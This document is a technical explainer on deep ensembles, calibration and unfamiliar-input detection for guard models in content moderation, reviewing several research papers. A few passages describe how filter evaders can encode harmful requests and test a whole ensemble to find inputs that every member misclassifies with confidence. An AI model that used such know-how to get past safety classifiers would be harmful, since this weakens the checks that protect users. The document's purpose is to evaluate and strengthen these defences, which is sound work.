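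The altered images came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of distortion applied at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion grew. The ensembles stayed the most accurate and had the lowest ECE under strong distortion. Network size did not explain this advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or strong distortion. Ensembles with five members achieved most of the gain.

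For the text test, Ovadia and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics. They then gave it posts on ten other topics. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics. Temperature scaling barely raised the entropy.

In the advertising test, the networks predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category values, such as codes for advertisers or devices, with random ones. The ensemble had the best AUROC and Brier score at most levels of randomization, although dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

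These results are good evidence that ensembles handle changed data better than single networks do. They are weaker evidence that disagreement is the reason, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is also high when every member spreads its probability across the classes in the same way. In one of the image tests, a single network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on unfamiliar images, and disagreement between members cannot explain that result.

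### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

To separate the two causes, researchers divide the ensemble's entropy into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The average member entropy measures how unsure the members are individually. The mutual information is whatever remains, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Here are four ensembles of three members, with entropies in nats:

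| Members' probabilities of harm | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.647 | 0.199 | 0.449 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 35%, 50%, 65% | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.030 |

For the first row, the average probability is 65%, so the total entropy is −0.65 log 0.65 − 0.35 log 0.35 = 0.647. Each member's own entropy is 0.199, because a probability of 5% is as certain as one of 95%. The difference, 0.449 when calculated from the unrounded values, comes entirely from the members' disagreement.

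In the second row, the total entropy is even higher, but the members agree completely. The message may be ambiguous, or so unfamiliar that no member detects evidence either way. A service that used only mutual information would miss the message, while one that used total entropy would send it to a reviewer.

In the third row, both measures are low, so they don't flag the message even if it is unfamiliar. No other formula based on these probabilities could distinguish an unfamiliar message from a familiar and plainly harmful one here, because both can produce the same three numbers.

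The fourth row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg cite from Wimmer and colleagues. The members' probabilities span 30 percentage points, but the mutual information is only 0.030 because each member is unsure. One proposed alternative averages the divergence between every pair of members. It does not help much in this example, giving 0.062 for the fourth row and 1.178 for the first. It also has no upper limit, so one member that gives a class a probability near zero can dominate the score. Gillis and Trappenberg do not name a best measure, because the best choice depends on the ensemble and on how the data have changed.

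### Why members can be wrong together

Members with the same training data and design can learn the same shortcuts, as in the toxicity examples of the previous section. Suppose they all recognize harmful requests by their explicit words. If a user writes such a request in a code that no member has learned to read, they may all classify it as harmless with 99% confidence. Sharing a pretrained model makes the members even more alike, which may be why averaging recovered so little of the AUROC that Kivlichan and colleagues' classifiers lost on news comments.

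Some networks also become more confident the further an input lies from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

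The proof follows an input x as it is multiplied by a growing number α:

1. Beyond some value of α, the scaled input αx stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is $z_k = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
3. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

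If the lead in a two-class problem is 0.5α, for example, confidence is 88% at α = 4 and 99.995% at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. More importantly, the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images. It also does not apply directly to guard models, because text cannot be scaled up by multiplication and language models contain operations that are not linear within regions.

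The theorem also concerns single networks, but it can be applied to each member of an ensemble. Far enough from the data, every member is almost certain, so the average member entropy approaches zero. The proof does not determine whether the members choose the same class. If five members all do, the total entropy and the mutual information approach zero too, and the ensemble gives no warning. If they split three to two, the mutual information approaches 0.673, which is a strong warning.

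Averaging logits rules out even the second possibility. An average of functions that are linear within regions is also linear within smaller regions, so the same proof applies to the combined logits. The confidence in one class eventually gets close to 100%, no matter how the members disagree.

Overconfidence far from the training data can be avoided. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities there. They also trained ReLU networks to give low-confidence predictions on images of random noise, searching near each image for the input that the network classified most confidently. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

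However, fixing overconfidence on inputs extremely far from the training data may not be enough. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a Bayesian treatment of the last layer with doing this, but rate a common version of it near or below the simplest baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Many unfamiliar inputs are probably close to the training data and resemble a known class in the features the network uses, as the letter "I" resembles a 1.

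### A direct test on photographs

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether disagreement identifies unfamiliar images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks, a standard design for image recognition, on 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then mixed in images outside those classes from nine other datasets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to textures, medical images and random noise.

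Their main measure was FPR@95, the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive, and researchers use both conventions. Suppose a test has 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images and the FPR@95 is 60%:

- If familiar images are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 950 of them also accepts 600 unfamiliar ones.
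- If unfamiliar images are the positive class, a threshold that catches 950 of them also flags 600 familiar ones.

Lower is better under either convention.

They compared entropy and mutual information with another score, the energy, which uses the logits directly:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy tends to be low for familiar inputs, which usually produce at least one large logit. It depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, because the difference is 10 in both cases. But the energy is −12 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so the second input looks less familiar.

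This advantage requires a separate logit for each class. If a two-class classifier has only one logit, the other is in effect fixed at zero, and the energy becomes log(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Ranking messages by energy is then the same as ranking them by p.

Averaged over the nine datasets, the results were:

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 86.0% | 62.1% |
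| Total entropy of the ensemble | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Average member entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Energy, single network | 88.6% | 47.7% |
| Energy, averaged over members | 90.2% | 43.4% |

Mutual information, the only score that measured disagreement alone, did worst. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, its FPR@95 was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for the entropy of a single network. The average member entropy, which does not measure disagreement, did as well as the total entropy.

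Changing the score also helped more than adding networks. For a single network, replacing entropy with energy lowered the FPR@95 by 14.4 points. Going from one network to five lowered it by only about 4 points with either score.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. A single network's energy score had an FPR@95 of 9.9% on images of tissue from bowel tumors, which look nothing like ordinary photographs. On ImageNet classes similar to the 200 training classes, no score in the comparison had an FPR@95 below 80%. A new way of phrasing a harmful request is probably more like the second case.

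### Why disagreement failed, and where it worked

Xia and Bouganis explain the failure by the limited room that unsure members have to disagree. Total entropy cannot exceed log K for K classes, so

$$I \le \log K - \text{average member entropy}$$

In a two-class problem where the average member entropy is 0.65, the mutual information can be at most 0.043. For many of the unfamiliar photographs, each network's predictions had high entropy, which kept the mutual information low on the images it was meant to detect. Familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member entropy also had similar mutual information, so disagreement usually added little to what the average member entropy already indicated, although the textures were a partial exception.

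The clearest exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information performed best. The dataset's creators selected unfamiliar images that a trained network classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their own networks were therefore also more confident on these images, which left room for the networks' predictions to disagree. They point to a similar finding in machine translation, where measures of disagreement detected when overconfident models copied unfamiliar text instead of translating it.

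This exception may matter more for harm detection than the averages do, because people who want to get past a filter also keep the inputs that a classifier gets confidently wrong. If they find those inputs by testing one model, other members may disagree and expose the attack. But if they can test the whole ensemble, they will keep the inputs that every member gets confidently wrong, so disagreement cannot reveal them.

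### Combining detectors instead of measuring disagreement

Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks, even if disagreement between members is a poor signal. Xia and Bouganis's explanation is that each member acts as a detector with its own mistakes. Suppose four members give uncertain predictions for a photograph of a striped fish, while the fifth confidently labels it a zebra. The average of their entropies is still high, so the four compensate for the fifth. On another photograph, a different member may fail. The ensemble benefits because its members make different mistakes across many images, even if they disagree no more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

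In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found that the same detection method can perform very differently on networks of the same design trained from different random seeds. One method they tested, RankFeat, removes the part of a network's internal features that is most likely to cause overconfidence. On the same unfamiliar images, its FPR@95 ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five networks. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

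Accuracy on familiar images does not reveal these differences. In one set of five networks trained on ImageNet, it ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. A developer who trains a single network and tests it only on familiar data therefore cannot know whether it will detect unfamiliar inputs well. Results varied less with other detection methods. With the highest class probability as the score, the same five networks had an FPR@95 between 55.7% and 61.0% on iNaturalist.

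Fang and colleagues report that ensembles gave substantially better and more stable detection across several network designs and with detectors based on logits, features and gradients. Their theoretical argument covers only simple linear classifiers on data from two bell-shaped clusters. For these, they show that an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data is no further from the level predicted by its accuracy on familiar data than its members' accuracies are, on average, from theirs. This result concerns accuracy after a shift, not detection of the shift.

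Their way of combining members also differs from Xia and Bouganis's. They average the members' logits or features first and then run the detector once, whereas Xia and Bouganis compute each member's energy and average the energies. The order can matter when confident members contradict each other:

| | Logits | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 10 and 0 | −10.0 |
| Second member | 0 and 10 | −10.0 |
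| Average of the energies | | −10.0 |
| Energy of the averaged logits | 5 and 5 | −5.7 |

Averaging the energies makes this input look familiar, because each member has one large logit. Averaging the logits first makes the input look less familiar, so that score also responds to disagreement. Operators who expect attacks like the ImageNet-O images could compare both scores on their own data.

### What the spread between members measures

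Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account of disagreement. They ask how well it estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce. In theory, this is the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters, calculated over all parameter values that are plausible given the training data. That calculation is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it with the bootstrap, which trains many networks, each with new random weights on the training examples.

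They proved that, under standard statistical assumptions, the bootstrap estimate approaches the theoretical value as the training set grows. They then split the estimate into a part caused by the choice of training data and a part caused by randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A deep ensemble varies only the training randomness. To measure both parts with ensembles of ten, they needed 110 networks: ten trained on the original data, and ten on each of ten reweighted versions.

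The table gives the average size of two quantities relative to the part caused by random training:

| Task | Part caused by the choice of data | Mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Randomness in training accounts for most of the estimated uncertainty in all four tasks, and a deep ensemble measures that part well. The ensemble captures roughly 62% (0.88/1.42) of the total uncertainty for news topics, and between about 54% and 78% across the four tasks.

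Their theory also clarifies the earlier problem with unsure members. For two classes and a large training set, mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}$$

where p is the true probability. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this gives 0.026 at p = 95% but only 0.005 at p = 50%. The same spread counts about five times as much when the true outcome is nearly certain. This is sensible for deciding where to collect more data, because more examples can remove doubt about a nearly certain outcome but not about a coin toss. It is less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which often push predictions towards the middle.

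Jain and Bates's main experiments measure uncertainty on ordinary test data, so they do not contradict Xia and Bouganis. Reweighting the training examples can show how predictions would change if some examples counted more than others, but it cannot add a kind of message that the training set lacks. Jain and Bates's proofs also assume that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities, which they acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks. An ensemble can therefore estimate its uncertainty well on familiar messages and still give no warning about a new kind of attack.

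### Text and large pretrained models

The text experiments used models very different from modern guard models. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small LSTM from random weights. Jain and Bates fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million parameters, to sort news articles into four topics. Guard models often have several billion parameters and learn nearly all of their features during pretraining.

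Gillis and Trappenberg cite two findings that suggest pretraining has opposing effects on the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch (2025) found that as models grow, the measured disagreement between supposedly independent members collapses. If this holds for guard models, low mutual information would be weak evidence that a message is familiar, because large members would agree on most messages anyway. But Fort and colleagues (2021) found that strong pretrained features greatly improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, especially those that resemble the training data. A large model could therefore be better at detecting new kinds of messages even as disagreement between members becomes less useful for detecting them.

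### Testing a detector before relying on it

A moderation service can estimate how well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs by removing one kind of attack, such as requests written in code, from the training data. After training the ensemble, the developer mixes the omitted messages with ordinary traffic and checks whether mutual information, average member entropy or energy ranks them highest. Repeating the test with other kinds of attack matters because the best score on ImageNet-O was the worst on average. If the members share a pretrained model whose training data included that kind of attack, the test will make detection look too easy.

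The developer should also count how many messages reviewers would have to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are unfamiliar, and a detector has an FPR@95 of 43% with familiar messages as the positive class. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar messages, the detector flags 57 of the unfamiliar messages and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495. Reviewers would have to read 552 messages, only about one in ten of them unfamiliar, and the detector would miss the other 43 unfamiliar messages.

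## Could one larger or cheaper model do the same job?

A single larger network can often match an ensemble of smaller ones on both familiar and shifted data. If the only problem is overconfidence on familiar data, temperature scaling takes even less compute. An ensemble makes most sense when a developer already has the best single model they can get and has the compute to run several versions of it.

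### What M members cost

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that each member of a deep ensemble needs its own training run, pass over every input and copy of the weights. A developer pays for training once but pays to run every member on each message, so the running cost soon matters more in a busy moderation service.

Steigerwald and colleagues give memory figures for their GermEval system, which stores weights in 4 bits each. The nine voters can run one after another, so that only one occupies memory at a time, or all at once:

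| Voters | GPU memory, one after another | GPU memory, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nine compact models (7 to 14 billion parameters) | 5–10 GB | 50–75 GB |
| Some with 128 billion parameters | 70–85 GB | 240–530 GB |

240 GB fits three large voters and six compact ones (3 × 70 + 6 × 5), and 530 GB fits six large voters and three compact ones. Running all voters at once takes as long as the slowest one, while running them in turn takes the sum of their times, but both require the same amount of computation.

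A vote can save computation by stopping once five of the nine voters agree. The first six GermEval voters were unanimous on about 90% of tweets, so stopping early would take an average of at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 votes per tweet. Averaging probabilities requires every member's output, so it can't stop early.

### One wide network in place of four

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), asked whether an ensemble offers anything that an equally accurate single network does not. In one comparison, they matched four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. They tested both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, on which networks tend to do worse:

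| | Four ResNet-18 networks | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Abe and colleagues also calculated, for each image, how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1, so the two methods mostly helped on the same images. Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18, and both methods have more room to improve on images it got badly wrong. They therefore made the same comparison between two single networks and between two ensembles, and found no significant difference from the original result.

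The ensemble and the wide network were equally accurate, but they may not have required equal computing resources. If "4" means that each layer has four times as many channels, the wide network has about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, or about four times as many as the whole ensemble. The experiment shows that one network can reproduce an ensemble's benefits, but not that it can do so with fewer resources. However, Abe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single large network performed about as well as an ensemble with a similar total number of weights.

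### Uncertainty and robustness on shifted data

An ensemble might still have an advantage if disagreement between its members contained extra information about unfamiliar images. To test this, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. For example, if two members give one of two classes probabilities of 90% and 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The mean prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the summed variance, which is also the amount by which averaging lowers the Brier score.

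The variance was higher on shifted photographs, but so was each member's own uncertainty. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for familiar and shifted images, differing by about 1% in the main examples. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that disagreement adds little to what the members' own uncertainty already indicates. An appendix to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* shows that disagreement can in principle behave differently in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. There, the variance rises away from the training data even among inputs with the same noise level.

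Abe and colleagues then tested robustness by comparing 93 single networks with 274 ensembles on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer collection made by the same procedure. Networks with lower error on familiar data usually have lower error on shifted data too, and the relationship is close to a straight line. An ensemble has what they call effective robustness only if its error on shifted data is lower than this line predicts. The single networks and the ensembles followed nearly the same line, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in error. The result was the same with log loss and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed several designs.

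The evidence on calibration is weaker. For a squared version of the calibration error on ImageNet, the line explained only about 11% of the variation, so a network's position relative to it means little. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had a somewhat lower ECE than their ECE on familiar images would predict, but this advantage did not appear on the other two pairs of datasets.

Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles are a convenient way to improve a network but offer no special protection against unfamiliar data. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable method, because training a single network to match one is not always easy. They limit their conclusion to neural networks, excluding random forests and other ensembles of decision trees.

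### The same choice for language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, examined the choice between one larger model and several smaller ones for models that predict the next word or word fragment. The log loss of a model with N parameters approximately follows

$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\eta}$$

where E is the loss that no model could avoid and the second term is the reducible loss. For the public model families they studied, η was between 0.19 and 0.31.

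If η is 0.25 in this formula, doubling a model's size multiplies its reducible loss by $2^{-0.25}$, or 0.84. Averaging two models therefore beats using one model of twice the size only if it removes more than 16% of their reducible loss. Averaging five models would have to remove more than 33% to beat one model five times the size.

Averaging removes less loss as models grow, because large models trained separately disagree less. But the loss that remains after averaging shrinks faster, so averaging removes a growing share of the reducible loss. In the Pythia family, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss that averaging removes by 0.63 and the remainder by 0.52. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that, with the total number of parameters and the dataset held constant, ensembles become competitive with a single larger model at large sizes.

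This is the best argument for ensembles of large models, but it depends on an estimate of E, which nobody can measure directly. The members of the main seed ensembles were also pretrained separately, which few developers of guard models can afford. When models shared more of their training before separating, their disagreement fell predictably.

### What the cheaper substitutes share

Cheaper methods save on training, memory or passes by making the members share something:

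| Method | What the members share | What varies | Training runs | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Design and data | All weights | M | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All weights | Which units are switched off | 1 | M |
| Snapshot ensemble | One training run | When the weights are saved | 1 | M |
| BatchEnsemble | Most weights | Scaling of each layer's inputs and outputs | 1 | M |
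| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | Pretrained weights | Small added matrices | M short ones | M |
| Weight averaging | One final network | Nothing after averaging | 1 to M | 1 |
| Distillation | One final network | Nothing after training | M + 1 | 1 |

Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions from repeated runs of one network with dropout turned on. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, by Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, describes this method and deep ensembles as two ends of a spectrum. Masksembles lies between them, using a fixed set of dropout masks instead of drawing new ones at random. A snapshot ensemble raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles during one training run and saves the weights at the end of each cycle.

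BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing weights among its members. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million shared weights, and each member adds only 8,192 scaling factors. Each member still has to process the input, so the number of passes does not fall.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, member m uses

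$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

where $B_m$ and $A_m$ are narrow matrices. In the layer above, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the original number. *Soft Specialists* (2026) notes that only these small matrices need a separate copy for each member, and that one machine can process all members of the ensemble in a single batch. Steigerwald and colleagues' voters are also adapters on a few base models. If the voters for the democratic order task shared their two base models, they might need roughly 100 GB instead of more than 400, although the paper does not make this estimate.

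*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes ensembles of LoRA adapters as keeping much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of a deep ensemble, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that these ensembles are much less diverse because their members start to differ only after pretraining. Both claims can be true of the same ensemble, since it can match several separately fine-tuned models while missing errors that shared pretraining caused.

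Weight averaging merges several networks into one by averaging their weights. It can fail even when the networks make identical predictions. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU units, one receiving x multiplied by 1 and the other x multiplied by −1, computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights gives both units a weight of 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. Averaging the two networks' predictions would have caused no error. Weight averaging is more promising for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that such models tend to end up in the same region of low loss.

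Distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's average probabilities. If three members average 68% for a class, the new network learns to predict 68% instead of 100%, so it can match the ensemble's lower confidence. But it outputs only one prediction, so the disagreement between members is lost unless the developer trains it to reproduce that too. Its predictions can also differ from the ensemble's on inputs unlike those used for distillation.

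If the aim is only to detect unfamiliar inputs, a single network may be enough. Gillis and Trappenberg's top tier for this task includes three methods that need only one pass. These methods measure an input's distance from the training data or how dense the training data are around it.

### How many independent networks is a substitute worth?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, put such methods on a common scale. Their deep ensemble equivalent is the smallest number of separately trained networks that performs as well as a given method with k passes:

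$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{log loss}_{\text{deep ensemble}}(l) \le \text{log loss}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\}$$

Both log losses are measured after temperature scaling. A value of 5 after 100 passes means that five separately trained networks would have been as good and would have needed only a twentieth of the computation in use. The following results are for CIFAR-10. SWAG, the second method, records how the weights vary late in training and draws new sets of weights from that distribution:

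| Method | VGG16, 5 passes | VGG16, 100 passes | WideResNet, 5 passes | WideResNet, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 2.6 | 33.8 | 1.3 | 100 |
| SWAG | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Dropout was barely better than a single network, even with 100 passes. Snapshot ensembles did much better, but their WideResNet score, equivalent to 100 separately trained networks, is probably misleading because Ashukha and colleagues suspect that those separate networks needed longer training. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, 100 snapshots were equivalent to only 6.2 separately trained networks.

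The columns for five passes are more relevant to a guard model, because few services could run 100. A snapshot ensemble of five performed as well as an ensemble of between 1.3 and 2.6 normally trained networks, partly because each snapshot is a weaker classifier. With VGG16, one snapshot misclassified 7.8% of images, compared with 5.8% for a normally trained network.

On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save several sets of weights from one training run typically needed between a fifth and half as much training as a deep ensemble of equal quality, but up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions. This is a poor trade-off for a service that trains a classifier once and runs it on millions of messages.

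A single network can also replace an ensemble by averaging its predictions over altered versions of the same input. On ImageNet, a network that did this with random crops and flips came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of passes. A moderation service would need an equivalent for text, such as small changes in spelling or wording that preserve the meaning, and these are harder to generate reliably.

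### A small second model

Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, tested a cheaper kind of ensemble on multiple-choice questions. They combined a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters with one of 1.5 billion, using

$$z = \alpha\,z_{\text{large}} + \beta\,z_{\text{small}}$$

They fitted α and β to minimize log loss on held-out questions. Because the two weights need not add up to 1, they also work as temperatures. The small model adds only about a fifth to the computation, whereas a second large model doubles it. On ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, the results were:

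| Classifier | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model | 2.075 | 13.05% | 86.59% |
| One large model, temperature scaled | 0.496 | 4.35% | 86.59% |
| Two large models averaged | 1.682 | 10.11% | 87.15% |
| Large and small model combined | 0.469 | 3.90% | 86.81% |

The unscaled model and the ensemble both had a higher log loss than a uniform guess among four options (1.386), even though they were right on about 87% of the questions. They must therefore have assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong answers. Averaging two models removed little of this overconfidence, while scaling with a single temperature removed most of it.

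The comparison is unfair to the ensemble because Akturk and colleagues scaled the single model but not the two-model ensemble. A scaled ensemble would probably have come close to the scaled single model or slightly beaten it, since the ensemble was only 0.56 points more accurate than the single model.

Adding the small model gave a modest but consistent improvement. Across four pairs of models and six datasets, the combination had a lower log loss than the scaled large model in all 24 cases and a lower ECE in 22, while accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The largest gains came from pairing a Llama model with a small Qwen model, which reduced log loss by 7% to 20%. This Qwen model was larger than the small Llama model in another pair, so the larger gains may come from its size rather than from mixing developers.

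A developer can also keep one model but train its adapter to represent several plausible corrections. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its version needs 1.003 times the training memory of an ordinary adapter, compared with about three times for a deep ensemble. In Akturk and colleagues' tests, a related method called BLoB had the lowest log loss on five of the six datasets, but its log loss on ARC-C was 1.347, so a developer could not rely on it without further calibration.

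### Designing a fair comparison

A developer choosing between an ensemble and a single guard model can compare them in five steps:

1. Set a budget for computation per message, and choose the best candidate of each kind that fits it.
2. Recalibrate every candidate, including the ensemble, on the same held-out messages.
3. Compare their log loss on new messages with the natural share of harmful ones.
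4. Compare their recall on harmful messages at the same false alarm rate.
5. Repeat the last two steps on shifted data without refitting the temperatures or thresholds.

For language models, computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A developer should therefore compare an ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter models with a single model of about 35 billion parameters, a large model paired with a small one, and a single 7-billion-parameter model with temperature scaling. If memory or response time is the tighter limit, the developer should equalize that instead of computation. The comparison should also include the computation used for training, even for models that were trained but not selected.

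Recalibration can change which method performs better. Ashukha and colleagues found that cropping and flipping the input worsened the log loss of deep ensembles on ImageNet before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. They fitted the temperature on one half of the test set and scored the other half, then swapped the halves, and averaged the results over five random splits. This scores every labelled item using a temperature fitted only to other items.

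Recall should be compared at the same false alarm rate, because a classifier can always catch more harmful messages by flagging more messages overall. The developer should choose each classifier's threshold on held-out data, then check that the false alarm rates are still similar on the test data. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing classifiers by how well their confidence detects their own errors, because each classifier makes different errors and is therefore tested on a different task. Recall avoids this problem because the harmful messages are the same for all candidates.

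Small test sets can make a chance difference look like a gain. Suppose a test set contains 250 harmful messages. The ensemble catches 20 that the single model misses, and the single model catches 10 that the ensemble misses. The ensemble's recall is 4 points higher, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. The developer should also repeat the training, because one lucky run can decide a close comparison.

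The shifted data could come from a newer period, another platform or a type of attack that the developer left out of training. In a comparison in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), C-LoRA, an adapter-based method, had an expected calibration error of 6.5% on questions like those it was trained on, but 26.5% on chemistry and 30.3% on physics questions.

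The developer can check whether the ensemble is more robust or just better overall by testing single models of several sizes and plotting their log loss on shifted data against their log loss on familiar data. If the ensemble falls on the line these models form, a single model that matches it on familiar data should also roughly match it on shifted data.
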